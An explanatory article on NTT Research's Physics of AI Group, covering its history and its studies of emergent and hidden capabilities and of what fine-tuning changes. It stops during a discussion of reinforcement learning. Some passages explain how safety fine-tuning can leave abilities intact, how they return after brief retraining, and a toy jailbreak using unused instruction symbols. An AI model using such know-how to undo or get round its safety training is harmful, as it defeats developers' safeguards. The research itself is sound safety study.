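# The Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group at NTT Research

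## The group, its people and its method

The Physics of Artificial Intelligence (PAI) Group is a small basic-research team at NTT Research, the Silicon Valley research arm of the Japanese technology company NTT. The physicist Hidenori Tanaka leads the group and moved it to Harvard University's Center for Brain Science in 2022. It studies how artificial neural networks learn. The researchers typically train small networks on artificial data whose rules they wrote, look for regularities, and check whether more realistic models show the same ones. Much of this work is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The group has studied why some abilities appear suddenly during training, how deeply retraining changes a finished model, and how prompts shift a language model's behaviour.

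### From a team in an optics lab to a group of its own

Tanaka studied physics before moving into AI. His web page lists a physics degree from Kyoto University, a doctorate in applied physics from Harvard in 2018 and a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford under Surya Ganguli and Daniel Fisher. His early papers cover topics such as self-replicating clusters of particles and the spread of engineered genes through a population. By 2019 he was co-writing work on the retina, with the phrase "from deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience" in its title.

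In 2020 he began to lead an AI team inside NTT's Physics and Informatics (PHI) Lab, which works mainly on computing with light. The lab wanted computers that use far less energy, and according to NTT Research (2025), it saw early on that this required some understanding of what neural networks do.

NTT Research's connection with Harvard began in autumn 2021 with a five-year joint project on how animals stay flexible when they navigate. The two institutions hoped the work would inform future AI systems (Harvard Office of Technology Development, *Collaboration with NTT Research to advance computational neurobiology*, 2022). The principal investigator was the neurobiologist Venkatesh Murthy, who directs Harvard's Center for Brain Science. Tanaka's team moved into the center in March 2022.

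In April 2024, the NTT Research Foundation gave the center money for postdoctoral research in what both sides call the "physics of intelligence". The gift runs for two years, can be renewed for up to three more, and would total over $1.7 million if renewed, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Gift establishes new program in physics of intelligence*. That is enough for two postdoctoral researchers plus equipment, travel and visiting speakers. NTT Research (2024) stated that Harvard has full control over the fund. NTT Research's chief executive, Kazu Gomi, told the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson* that NTT chose Harvard after "some bidding process" and that the option to extend was meant to spare the researchers pressure for quick products (Chae, Djerdjerian and Fields, *Harvard Center for Brain Science Receives Up to $1.7 Million Gift*). The resulting CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence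 was still running in July 2026, with Tanaka as its director.

On 10 April 2025 NTT Research took the team out of the PHI Lab and made it a separate group. The core team at launch was three people: Tanaka, the research scientist Maya Okawa and the postdoctoral fellow Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who had first joined as an intern while a graduate student at the University of Michigan. In October 2025 the child psychiatrist Mai Uchida joined while keeping her posts at Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital. According to NTT Research (2025), her projects concern empathy, critical feedback and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

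NTT Research uses slightly different names for the same team. One version of the team's web page is headed *Physics of Artificial Intelligence Laboratories*, and another has "Group" in place of "Laboratories". The company's July 2026 press release, *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently*, uses "Group" almost everywhere and "Lab" once, in a short description of the team's research near the end.

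It is harder to say who belongs to the team, because nearly everything it publishes is a collaboration. Regular partners include Murthy and the psychologist Tomer Ullman at Harvard, Gautam Reddy at Princeton (a former NTT scientist), Ganguli at Stanford and the engineer Robert Dick at Michigan. People also move between institutions. The July 2026 release covers a paper on language models' "beliefs" with seven authors, but only Tanaka and Eric Bigelow give the PAI Group as an affiliation. Lubana lists only Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Bigelow lists Goodfire, Harvard and the group. For another paper in the same release, on how language models organize emotions, both men are listed under the group and not under Goodfire. So "the group's work" can only mean work that its members co-wrote, often with an outside researcher as first author.

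### What the group says it is for

NTT Research gave the new group three goals. The first is to better understand AI's mechanisms, so that developers can build in ethics "from within, rather than through a patchwork of fine-tuning". The second is to create controllable artificial settings, as experimental physicists do, and observe step by step how AI systems learn and predict in them. The third is to repair trust between people and AI through "improved operations and data control", though the announcement is vague about what this means.

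These are aims from a corporate press release, and the first is by far the most ambitious. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, is a standard way to make a model polite, honest or unwilling to help with crime. Calling it a patchwork suggests that it hides unwanted behaviour without removing it. The group has evidence on that point, some of it from before the launch, but this evidence falls far short of showing how to build a model that does not need such fixes.

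Tanaka's public argument for a physics of AI is partly historical. People built steam engines before they worked out thermodynamics, and he regards AI as a similar invention whose science has yet to be developed. According to Ubergizmo's *NTT Research Launches New Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group* (2025), he told the audience at NTT's Upgrade 2025 event that AI will inevitably surpass human intelligence in many dimensions, and that people should seek harmony with it through understanding instead of resisting it. He contrasted gloomy Western stories about AI with a more hopeful Japanese tradition, and warned against letting AI reinforce political and social polarization. He described AI as "a dream box for the science of intelligence" rather than a black box.

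When Harvard's programme began, Tanaka described AI systems as "more accessible to testing and measurement than the human brain", and said he hoped to find mathematical principles common to natural and artificial intelligence. He is plainly right about access, since a researcher can read every number inside an artificial network, change one of them, or retrain the network with a single fact left out, and no neuroscientist can do that with a person. It is less certain that common principles can be found. Thermodynamics succeeded because a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, sum up the behaviour of an enormous number of molecules, and nobody knows yet whether a network trained on human language has a comparably short description. Murthy told his department, for Harvard MCB's *New Fellowship Program with Center for Brain Science*, that he thinks the attempt is reasonable given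 how well physics has done with other natural phenomena. He was franker about the difficulty with the *Crimson* reporters, asking, "How do you explain intelligent behavior in equations or in physics terms?"

### Networks, training and hidden abilities

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". It consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by its own numbers w₁, w₂, …, adds up the products and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum, which gives the output *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). The numbers w are the network's **weights**. They hold what the network has learned and stay fixed in ordinary use. The outputs of the inner units are the network's **activations**, which change with the input.

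Training sets the weights. The researcher picks a loss, L, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. In one **training step** the computer works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers L:

new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many thousands of these steps, the network usually gets good at the task. The researcher chooses the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but the steps determine the weights. This is why people call these systems black boxes. Every weight is open to inspection, but a list of a billion numbers doesn't explain how the network does the task.

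**Pretraining** is the first, long round of training on a large body of data, such as a good part of the public web. **Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller dataset, usually with smaller steps, to change how the model behaves. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where the weights are the position and the loss is the height. Tanaka used this picture to explain a paper he wrote with Lubana and others about image classifiers that recognize a fish by the background instead of by its shape. He told NTT Research (2023) that ordinary fine-tuning "is just exploring the valley", whereas making the network rely on shape means crossing a mountain into another valley.

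Two kinds of network matter for what follows. A **transformer** is the design behind today's language models. It processes text as a sequence of word-pieces. At each position, it draws in information from other positions, weighting each according to the text's content. Developers pretrain it to predict the next word-piece. A **diffusion model** generates images. In training, the computer adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in stages, guided by a caption or label.

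To find out what a network represents internally, researchers often train a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations (or sometimes its finished outputs). Probes need little computation. In one paper, the Harvard programme and several partners used them to flag high-stakes conversations with a language model, with about a millionth of the computation that standard monitors need, according to the summary in NTT Research's *NTT Scientists Contribute Fifteen Research Papers to NeurIPS 2025* (2025). A well-known weakness is that a probe on activations can detect information that is present in a network even if the network doesn't use it.

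Much of the group's research also relies on a distinction between having an ability and showing it. A language model may get a sum wrong when a user simply asks for the answer, but get it right when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The weights are the same both times, so the model must have had the ability on the first try. A **capability**, in this sense, is something a model can do under some method of eliciting it, even if ordinary prompts don't reveal it. One clean, repeatable success is therefore enough to show that a model has a capability. Showing that a model lacks one is harder, which is a problem for anyone testing for dangerous skills, because a failure shows only that one way of asking did not work.

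### Mice, fruit flies and small networks

The team's early papers at NTT used physics more literally than most of the later ones. In 2020 Tanaka, Daniel Kunin, Daniel Yamins and Ganguli published a method for pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. Their method works "without any data", in the words of the paper's title, although one would expect to need data to tell which weights matter. NTT counted over 750 citations to the paper by the 2025 launch. Two papers from 2021, both with Kunin, dealt with symmetry. In physics, Emmy Noether's theorem ties each continuous symmetry of a system to a quantity that stays constant. For example, if the laws are the same today as tomorrow, the system conserves energy. Networks have symmetries too. In many networks, one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out without changing the output. This raises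 the question of what stays constant during training as a result, and what disrupts it in practice, hence the "broken conservation laws" in one of the titles.

The group's work most relevant to alignment draws less on the mathematics of physics and more on its experimental methods. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) call this approach "model experimental systems" and compare it to neuroscience. Researchers who want to understand the human brain often begin with mice or fruit flies, which they can control and measure far more closely, and then test the resulting hypotheses on the human brain. The group uses small networks in the same way to study larger ones.

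The researchers start with a phenomenon that people have noticed in large models. They then design a **synthetic task**, an artificial training problem that keeps the phenomenon and discards nearly everything else. They train networks on this task while varying one feature of the data at a time, take measurements throughout training, and form a hypothesis about the mechanism. Finally, they look for that mechanism in larger models.

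In the same paper, Okawa and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for animals in unusual colours. It got lizards and goldfish right, but with a panda it tended to change the lighting or the background instead of the animal. They think the likely reason is that its training images didn't include pandas in different colours. This is hard to confirm, because nobody can easily say what was in the vast collection of web images used to train the model, or retrain it with a few blue pandas added. In their own artificial world of circles and triangles, they know every combination in the training data and can change how often each appears, so they can tell when the network draws something new.

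The group did not invent this method. Okawa and colleagues credit Lewis and others with a similar approach to a model that matches images with text. The method's obvious weakness is the simplicity of the artificial world, which has three properties (shape, colour and size) with two values each, making eight kinds of object. The training set holds 5,000 samples, while a modern model learns from billions of examples of almost everything people write or photograph. A regularity found in the artificial world might result from that simplicity, and might disappear or be obscured by many other effects in a modern model.

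The authors concede most of this. They write that mechanisms found in animals do not carry over directly to human medicine, and that their observations are likewise not "definitive conclusions" about large generative models. They claim to offer a set of concepts, a list of features of the data worth varying, and hypotheses for others to test on larger systems.

That is a fair reply, though it lowers the value of the results along with the risk. The comparison with animals also weakens the case for small models in one way and strengthens it in another. A mouse and a human share an ancestor and much of their anatomy, which gives a biologist some reason to expect a mechanism found in one to appear in the other. A small transformer and a large one similarly share a design and a training rule, but they do not share their data, and the group's hypotheses are very often about the data. On the other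 hand, ethics rightly limits what a biologist can do to a human brain to test an idea from mice, while an AI researcher can usually check an idea from a toy network in a large model whose weights are public.

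## How the ability to combine concepts emerges

Okawa and colleagues built their artificial world of circles and triangles to find out when an image generator becomes able to draw things like a blue panda. Researchers call this ability **compositional generalization**, which means combining learned concepts that never appeared together in training. In the group's experiments, it emerged late and fairly suddenly, after a long period in which the network seemed to make no progress.

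### A cube of concepts

In the paper, a **concept variable** is a property such as colour, and its values are the options, here red and blue. A **concept class** fixes the values of the chosen variables, as in "small red circle", and leaves everything else free, such as where the circle sits in the picture. The **concept distance** between two classes is the number of variables on which they differ, so a small red circle is at distance 1 from a small blue circle and at distance 3 from a large blue triangle. In a **concept graph**, each class is a point, and lines join the classes at distance 1 from each other. For the eight classes in this artificial world, the graph is a cube.

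Okawa and colleagues define a capability as the ability to change one concept variable to a desired value. A network with the colour capability can turn red objects blue whatever their shape, while a network that has only memorized its training images can't, even if it reproduces those images perfectly.

They trained a diffusion model on four corners of the cube: the large red circle and the three classes that differ from it in one respect (large red triangle, small red circle, large blue circle). This is the smallest set from which the network could learn to change all three variables. Each image came with a short code instead of a caption, so that problems understanding language could not affect the results. Of the four unseen classes, three are at distance 1 from the nearest training class, and the small blue triangle is at distance 2.

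During training, the researchers repeatedly asked the network for 50 images of each class and used three probes to check the shape, colour and size. An image counted as correct only if all three matched the request.

The network had learned rough shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Up to about the 10th, it strongly favoured red, the colour of three of its four training classes. Around the 20th, it began to draw blue objects at distance 1. It drew the small blue triangle in the wrong colour until around the 40th epoch, when it quite abruptly got it right. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth variable, the order was the same, with distance 1 first, then 2, then 3.

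### Why the last combination comes late

The three probes show that the network could produce the small blue triangle's shape and size well before it could reliably produce its colour, which delayed the full combination. Suppose it gets shape and size right 95% of the time and colour 10% of the time. The average is a promising 67%, but the chance of getting all three right, if they are independent, is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. The product stays near zero until the slowest skill improves, and then it rises sharply. Okawa and colleagues call this multiplicative emergence and suggest that it partly explains the sudden gains seen in large models.

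They illustrate the idea with a toy formula. Suppose a task needs *n* basic skills, and at each training step the network has a probability *p* of acquiring any skill it still lacks. The chance that it still lacks a given skill after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)^*t*, so the chance that it has all *n* is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With *p* = 0.05, the network has a single skill with probability 0.64 at step 20 and 0.95 at step 60. For four skills together, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.83. The delay grows slowly with the number of skills. The network reaches an even chance of having one skill at step 14, four skills at step 36, and sixteen at step 62. A network that keeps acquiring basic skills would soon be able to combine very many of them, which is encouraging for capabilities but less so for safety.

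However, the formula explains the delay better than it explains the jump. The probability of having one skill climbs from 10% to 90% between about steps 2 and 45, while the same climb for all four skills takes slightly longer, from about step 16 to step 71. Okawa and colleagues describe the learning curves as much sharper when a task combines more skills, but this is true only relative to the time already elapsed, which is why the four-skill curve looks steeper only on a logarithmic time axis. The formula also assumes that skills are independent, equally hard and never forgotten. In the experiment, colour was plainly harder to learn than the other skills, and this delay contributed a lot to the jump at epoch 40.

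### Is the jump an artefact of the score?

A few months earlier, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, had used much the same arithmetic to argue against emergence. Other researchers had reported abilities that small language models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that the chance *q* of getting one word-piece right rises smoothly with a model's size. If only a perfect answer earns a point, the score for an answer of *L* word-pieces is roughly *q*^*L*, which stays near zero and then rises steeply. If the score is instead the number of wrong word-pieces, the improvement is gradual.

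They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly. The jump disappeared when they scored answers by the number of wrong digits, and with more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

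Okawa and colleagues cite this as concurrent work with similar claims, and the two formulas have the same form. But Okawa and colleagues call the smooth, additive score deceptive, while Schaeffer and colleagues call the sharp one a mirage. For many purposes the sharp score is the one that matters. Someone who asks for a small blue triangle and gets a small red one has not received two thirds of what they wanted, and the same goes for a computer program with one fatal error. However, Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed that emergence is *unpredictable*, and the multiplicative account supports them here, because tracking shape, size and colour separately would have given some warning that the model would learn to produce the small blue triangle.

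In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues replied that partial credit can be meaningless. For example, 10 plus 11 is 21, and the answers 22 and 11 get the same partial credit because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. They proposed a stricter definition, under which a capability is emergent if (1) performance improves nonlinearly on a task that needs it, (2) several tasks improve this way at once, and (3) the improvement coincides with the model learning some structure in the data that the capability depends on.

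They then trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and with rules about which words belong together, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it went from almost never to almost always choosing subjects, verbs and objects that fit together. Shortly afterwards it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences around given words. These jumps appeared under every score the researchers used, including ones that give partial credit, so scoring alone can't explain them.

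The model took longer to learn which descriptions, such as "tall", fit which things. To explain when this happens, Lubana and colleagues borrowed percolation theory, the branch of physics that describes how isolated clusters join up as links are added. Here, the things and the descriptions are two sets of dots, with a line wherever the training text pairs two of them. If the text describes a man as both tall and stoic, and a lawyer only as tall, a path leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "stoic", and the model could infer that lawyers can be stoic too. With few lines, the dots form only small clusters, and such inferences rarely reach far. Once the number of lines passes a threshold, the clusters merge into one big cluster.

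For *E* things and *K* descriptions, the threshold is roughly √(*E* × *K*) lines. With 90 things and 1,800 descriptions, that is about 400 lines out of a possible 162,000. So the theory predicts that four times as many descriptions should double the training needed. The measured curves for matching descriptions to things fit this prediction. For unscrambling sentences, though, the training needed grew as *K*^1.5, and nearly as *K*² in a variant with twice as many things. The researchers have no explanation for this. The theory can therefore predict when the model learns the underlying structure, but not yet when it can use that structure for another task.

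### What decides the order

Distance on the cube only roughly predicts what a network will learn first, because colour and shape may not be equally easy to learn. How often a concept appears also matters. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large blue circles in the training data from 0 to 300 and found that the network learned to change colour once there were about 10. When they varied the number of large red triangles in the same way, the network needed more of them to learn to change shape. It also needed more examples to produce unseen combinations than to produce the classes in the training data.

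They see a possible use for this in safety. Developers often try to remove harmful material from training data, but they can't catch everything, and a threshold would mean they don't have to. The suggestion is reasonable but far from a usable rule. The two thresholds differ even in a world of eight objects, and nobody can infer from them how many stray documents on a topic such as a dangerous chemical could be in a large language model's training data without the model learning from them. The test also relied on ordinary prompts, which the group later found can miss an ability that a network already has.

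The ordering partly held on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Okawa and colleagues used gender, smiling and hair colour as the concepts, and the network again tended to learn combinations at distance 1 before the one at distance 2. However, one distance-1 combination improved even before the classes in the training data. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of women in the photographs.

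Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for a more precise measure of what makes a concept easy to learn. Their **concept signal** is how much the image changes when a concept's value changes, written |∂G/∂zᵢ|, where G is the process that turns a list of concept values z into an image. If the reds and blues in the training images contrast strongly, the colour signal is strong, and the network can lower its loss a good deal by getting colours right. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The networks learned colour faster when the colours contrasted more, and learned size faster when the sizes differed more.

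Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, worked out why in a setting simple enough for exact mathematics. They replaced the pictures with points in space and had the network learn to copy its input. Each concept is a cluster of points, at distance μ from the origin (the strength of its signal) and with spread σ (the diversity of its examples). In a network with one layer, the share of a concept learned by time *t* is approximately

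1 − e^(−at), with a = σ² + μ²/s

where *s* is the number of concepts. When the spread is small, doubling a concept's signal makes the network learn it about four times as fast. More varied examples help as well.

In deeper networks, the output for an unseen combination first moved towards the right answer, then bent back towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and finally turned towards the right answer again, so the error fell, rose and fell again. According to the theory, links between different concepts grow early on and may happen to help, until the strongest concept suppresses them. Yang and colleagues then found the same pattern in a diffusion model that was learning to draw small blue circles. Someone who tested that model while the error was rising could conclude that it was getting worse at combining concepts, when more training would have fixed the problem.

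### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Park and colleagues had noticed a related bend when they plotted each network's progress with colour on one axis and size on the other. When size had the stronger signal, a network asked for a small blue circle at first moved towards drawing small red ones, then turned sharply towards the correct answer. It still produced wrong images for a while after the turn. The researchers suspected that the network could already combine the two concepts at this point, but that the ordinary prompt did not bring out this ability.

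They took copies of the network saved at different points in training and tried two other ways of asking for a small blue circle:

- They changed the network's internal version of the prompt, adding a "blue" component and subtracting some of the "large" component.
- They exaggerated the prompt itself, asking for a much purer blue than the training data contained.

Both methods worked from about step 6,000 in all five training runs. Ordinary prompts needed about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. The path also turned at about step 6,000. Park and colleagues concluded that generative models have **hidden capabilities**, which they learn suddenly and consistently during training but which ordinary prompts may not elicit.

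They got a similar result with incomplete captions. They hid the word "red" in half the captions for red triangles, which encouraged the network to treat redness as part of being a triangle. Exaggerated prompts for a blue triangle worked after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

The gap was wider on CelebA. The training photographs included men with and without hats, but only women without them. After two million training steps, the network still drew a hatless woman when asked for a woman with a hat. When the researchers changed its internal representations, it could produce women with hats from around step 500,000. In another test, with smiling women as the unseen combination, the path turned, but the network never fully reached the target with ordinary prompts.

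The researchers cite timing as evidence that their interventions revealed an ability to combine colour with size that the network had already learned. Both interventions failed on copies of the network saved earlier in training, then began to work at about the same step, regardless of the random numbers with which training had started. If pushing the network hard enough in the direction of "blue" could make it draw something blue without that ability, the push should have worked on the earlier copies too.

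This is good evidence, but the two methods are not fully independent, since both amount to pushing the network's input towards blue. The researchers also tried several strengths of each, and for exaggerated prompts they reported the best result. In a third method, which differed more from the other two, they took the part of the finished network that processes the prompt and put it into earlier copies. In some runs this brought out the ability at about the same time as the other methods, but in others it did not. An untried method might still have worked before the turn, though the consistent timing makes this less likely.

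Park and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it. They point out that language models did poorly on several BIG-Bench tasks but scored much higher when other researchers had them write out their reasoning first. They also found that exaggerated prompts helped Stable Diffusion combine concepts, although they present this only as a proof of concept.

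### Tests in larger language models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent test of the learning order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested saved copies of language models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights on simple tasks and on combinations of these. One combined task was to turn a verb into its "-ing" form and then put it in capitals, so that "write" becomes "WRITING". Of 76 combined tasks, 54 emerged no earlier than their components, 19 emerged before one component, and 3 emerged before both.

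That is decent support for the idea that models learn the parts first, but there are too many exceptions to treat it as a law. Tasks also emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but only when "emerged" meant reaching a fixed accuracy. The agreement dropped substantially when it meant reaching some fraction of a model's own best score. Liu and colleagues gave no credit for partly correct answers and set out to measure order rather than suddenness, so their results can't settle the dispute with Schaeffer and colleagues.

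*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) trained language models on sentences built with known grammatical transformations and found that the models' ability to combine these transformations in new ways was still limited after fine-tuning.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that language models of the same size, trained from different random starting weights, tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it completely. Larger models are more likely to succeed. The split between models of the same size is hard to reconcile with a purely measurement-based explanation of sudden emergence, because if ability depended smoothly on size, these models should get similar scores. The researchers also followed ten training runs at each of five sizes in Pythia, a family of small open language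 models. Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for the task.

Those results resemble Park and colleagues' findings with diffusion models, where ordinary prompts succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The models from the failed runs turned out to have the ability too. Researchers could check whether the same is true of the language models that fail, by intervening on their activations as well as prompting them.

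## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

A network can have an ability before ordinary prompts reveal it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network can also keep an ability it no longer shows. For example, developers fine-tune language models to stop producing toxic text, and the models mostly stop. Fine-tuning might delete the old ability, make the model rely on a different one, or change only what happens to the old ability's output. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes the underlying ability much.

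The paper is only partly the PAI Group's work. According to its credit statement, Lubana conceived the direction, Samyak Jain led the experiments and Robert Kirk ran the tests on story-writing models. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, was the main senior adviser, and Tanaka was one of four other advisers. The paper's forerunner was *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), the paper about classifiers that recognize a fish by its background.

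### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues treat each input as having two parts, an instruction that identifies a task and some data *x* to apply it to. They say a model has the capability *f* if, for every input with that instruction, a linear readout from at least one of its layers gives the correct answer, *f*(*x*). A linear readout is a weighted sum of activations, about the simplest kind of probe. By this definition, a model can have a capability even if its final output is always wrong, because later layers may spoil a correct intermediate result.

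The definition also limits a capability to a range of inputs. For example, an 8-bit adder can add, although it fails on numbers that need more than 8 bits.

Suppose fine-tuning turns *f* into *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a further step, and this gives the right answer on every fine-tuning example. If it also gives the right answer on every other example of the new task, *f* is **strongly relevant** to that task. If it works only on the fine-tuning examples, *f* is **weakly relevant**. For example, if the task is to finish a film review in the same tone, recognizing the reviewer's overall opinion is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is weakly relevant, because it works for many reviews but fails when a reviewer calls a film "definitely not bad".

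When the old capability is only weakly relevant, the researchers call *g* a **wrapper**. They could often trace it to a few components in the later half of the network.

### A model that counts the wrong letter

In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained a transformer with about 3 million weights on strings of the letters a, b and c. One of its five tasks was to count how often a given letter appeared among the last 40. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about a's and 0.1% about b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using only strings that had exactly one more b than a.

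The model can do well on such strings either by learning to count b's or by counting a's, as it already does, and adding one. In the second case, *f* is counting a's and *g* is adding one. A model that takes this shortcut will answer correctly on these strings, but given a string with 3 a's and 7 b's, it will answer 4 instead of 7.

After 10,000 fine-tuning steps, each about a hundredth of the size used in pretraining, the model was right on 100% of strings that fitted the pattern and 0% of those that did not. Its accuracy at counting a's on ordinary strings had fallen from 100% to 17.5%, so judging by its answers, it appeared to have largely lost the old ability.

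When a fifth of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern, the model learned to count b's correctly on 86% of ordinary strings. But when every string fitted the pattern, even a model that had often been trained to count b's in pretraining, and could already do so almost perfectly, fell to about 20%.

### Evidence that the old ability survives

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues estimated which neurons most hurt performance at counting a's and deleted them. When the fine-tuning steps were small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and reduced performance at counting b's. They also used Tracr, a tool that translates a written program directly into a transformer's weights, to build a network whose counting method they knew in advance. After they fine-tuned this network on strings with the pattern, deleting a single weight improved its accuracy at counting a's by over 60%.

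This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because deleting neurons adds nothing to the network. The researchers used the old task to choose which neurons to delete, but it is hard to see how removing a dozen of them could create a counting procedure.

Probes gave a similar result. In most cases a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations, at roughly the same layers as before fine-tuning.

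The researchers also introduced **reverse fine-tuning**, which retrains the fine-tuned model on its original task to see how quickly the old ability returns. The ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps when it was strongly relevant to the new task, and in about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. For comparison, a model that had learned only to count b's needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and did so only with larger steps. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, so in the weakly relevant case the speed of relearning is much weaker evidence than the pruning.

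In these experiments, the model was simply learning something else, and nobody had tried to remove the old ability. So the researchers also trained models to give a wrong answer (the number of b's) whenever the instruction was to count a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the right answers about as quickly as before.

They then pretrained models closer to real language models, with 91 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of AI-written children's stories with labels for features such as a plot twist or a bad ending. Next, they fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. When they trained only on stories without twists, 44% or 69% of the resulting stories still had one, depending on the step size. A harsher method, pairing stories that had no twist with the instruction to include one, worked better. The table shows how often twists appeared when they reversed this training, compared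 with a model that had never seen a twist.

| Model | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop, larger steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained to stop, smaller steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that could once write twists relearned the skill faster, but the comparison model had caught up by step 3,000. These percentages are also rough. Almost all of the paper's figures for twists are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on about 16 stories, and the classifier that checked for twists was 92% accurate. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted the text of stories with twists, which gives firmer evidence. On this measure, the retrained models improved within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

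### When fine-tuning does damage

The old ability did not always survive. In the trained counting network, the probes became less accurate when the researchers combined larger fine-tuning steps with a weakly relevant ability. In the Tracr network, larger steps changed which letters the network attended to only when the fine-tuning strings did not offer the shortcut. After fine-tuning with the largest steps, reverse fine-tuning with small steps failed to restore the old ability. Larger steps are clearly more destructive, but the two networks differ in which abilities are most at risk.

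An experiment with image generators seems at first to contradict the wrapper idea. Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. The only small objects in the training data were triangles, and when asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. The researchers tried to correct this by fine-tuning the model on one missing combination at a time. Adding large blue triangles didn't help, and adding small circles overwrote what the model had already learned about colour and shape.

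Fine-tuning thus failed to teach a simple distinction but wiped out older knowledge. Step size may explain part of this, because Okawa and colleagues used steps as large as those in the original training, while Jain and colleagues mostly used much smaller ones. It is also unclear how much the image generator forgot. Okawa and colleagues judged it by its finished pictures, and the counting model would also have failed a test of its output. Nobody deleted neurons from the image generator or retrained it to see how fast the old concepts returned.

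### Was the ability really kept?

The experiments support some meanings of "kept" better than others. The network may not use what a probe detects. In the story experiment, the probes also tested only whether a model could recognize a twist. Jain and colleagues point out that a model needs this ability to write one, but many readers can recognize a good twist without being able to write one.

Fast relearning is also ambiguous, because a model might keep the whole ability or only a few useful parts and rebuild the rest. The comparison models partly control for this, since they had also learned to count or tell stories. Pruning is more convincing because it involves no relearning, but the researchers reported it only for the counting network and similar artificial tasks.

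If a few hundred training steps can restore a dangerous ability, it makes little practical difference to safety whether the model had kept all of it or half. But someone designing a better method needs to know what is left to remove.

Based on their results, Jain and colleagues warned that a model's safe behaviour may be a thin layer over abilities it still has, and that a developer who later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove that layer. This fits NTT Research's description of fine-tuning as a patchwork. However, the claim about unrelated purposes goes further than the paper's experiments, in which reverse fine-tuning used the same task that the model had stopped performing. The researchers cite similar work by others for more realistic settings.

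They also built a toy version of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. They pretrained a model with three symbols for "count" and used only one of them in fine-tuning. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when given that symbol, but counted them perfectly when given either of the other two, provided it had practised counting b's often enough in pretraining.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

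In the experiments so far, the researchers supplied examples of the output they wanted. Developers also use **reinforcement learning**, in which a model produces its own answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches language models anything new.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each of them many attempts at the same problems. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

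1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 0.02, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt and 92% for 128. An ability that looks almost absent on the first attempt can therefore be easy to find with more attempts.

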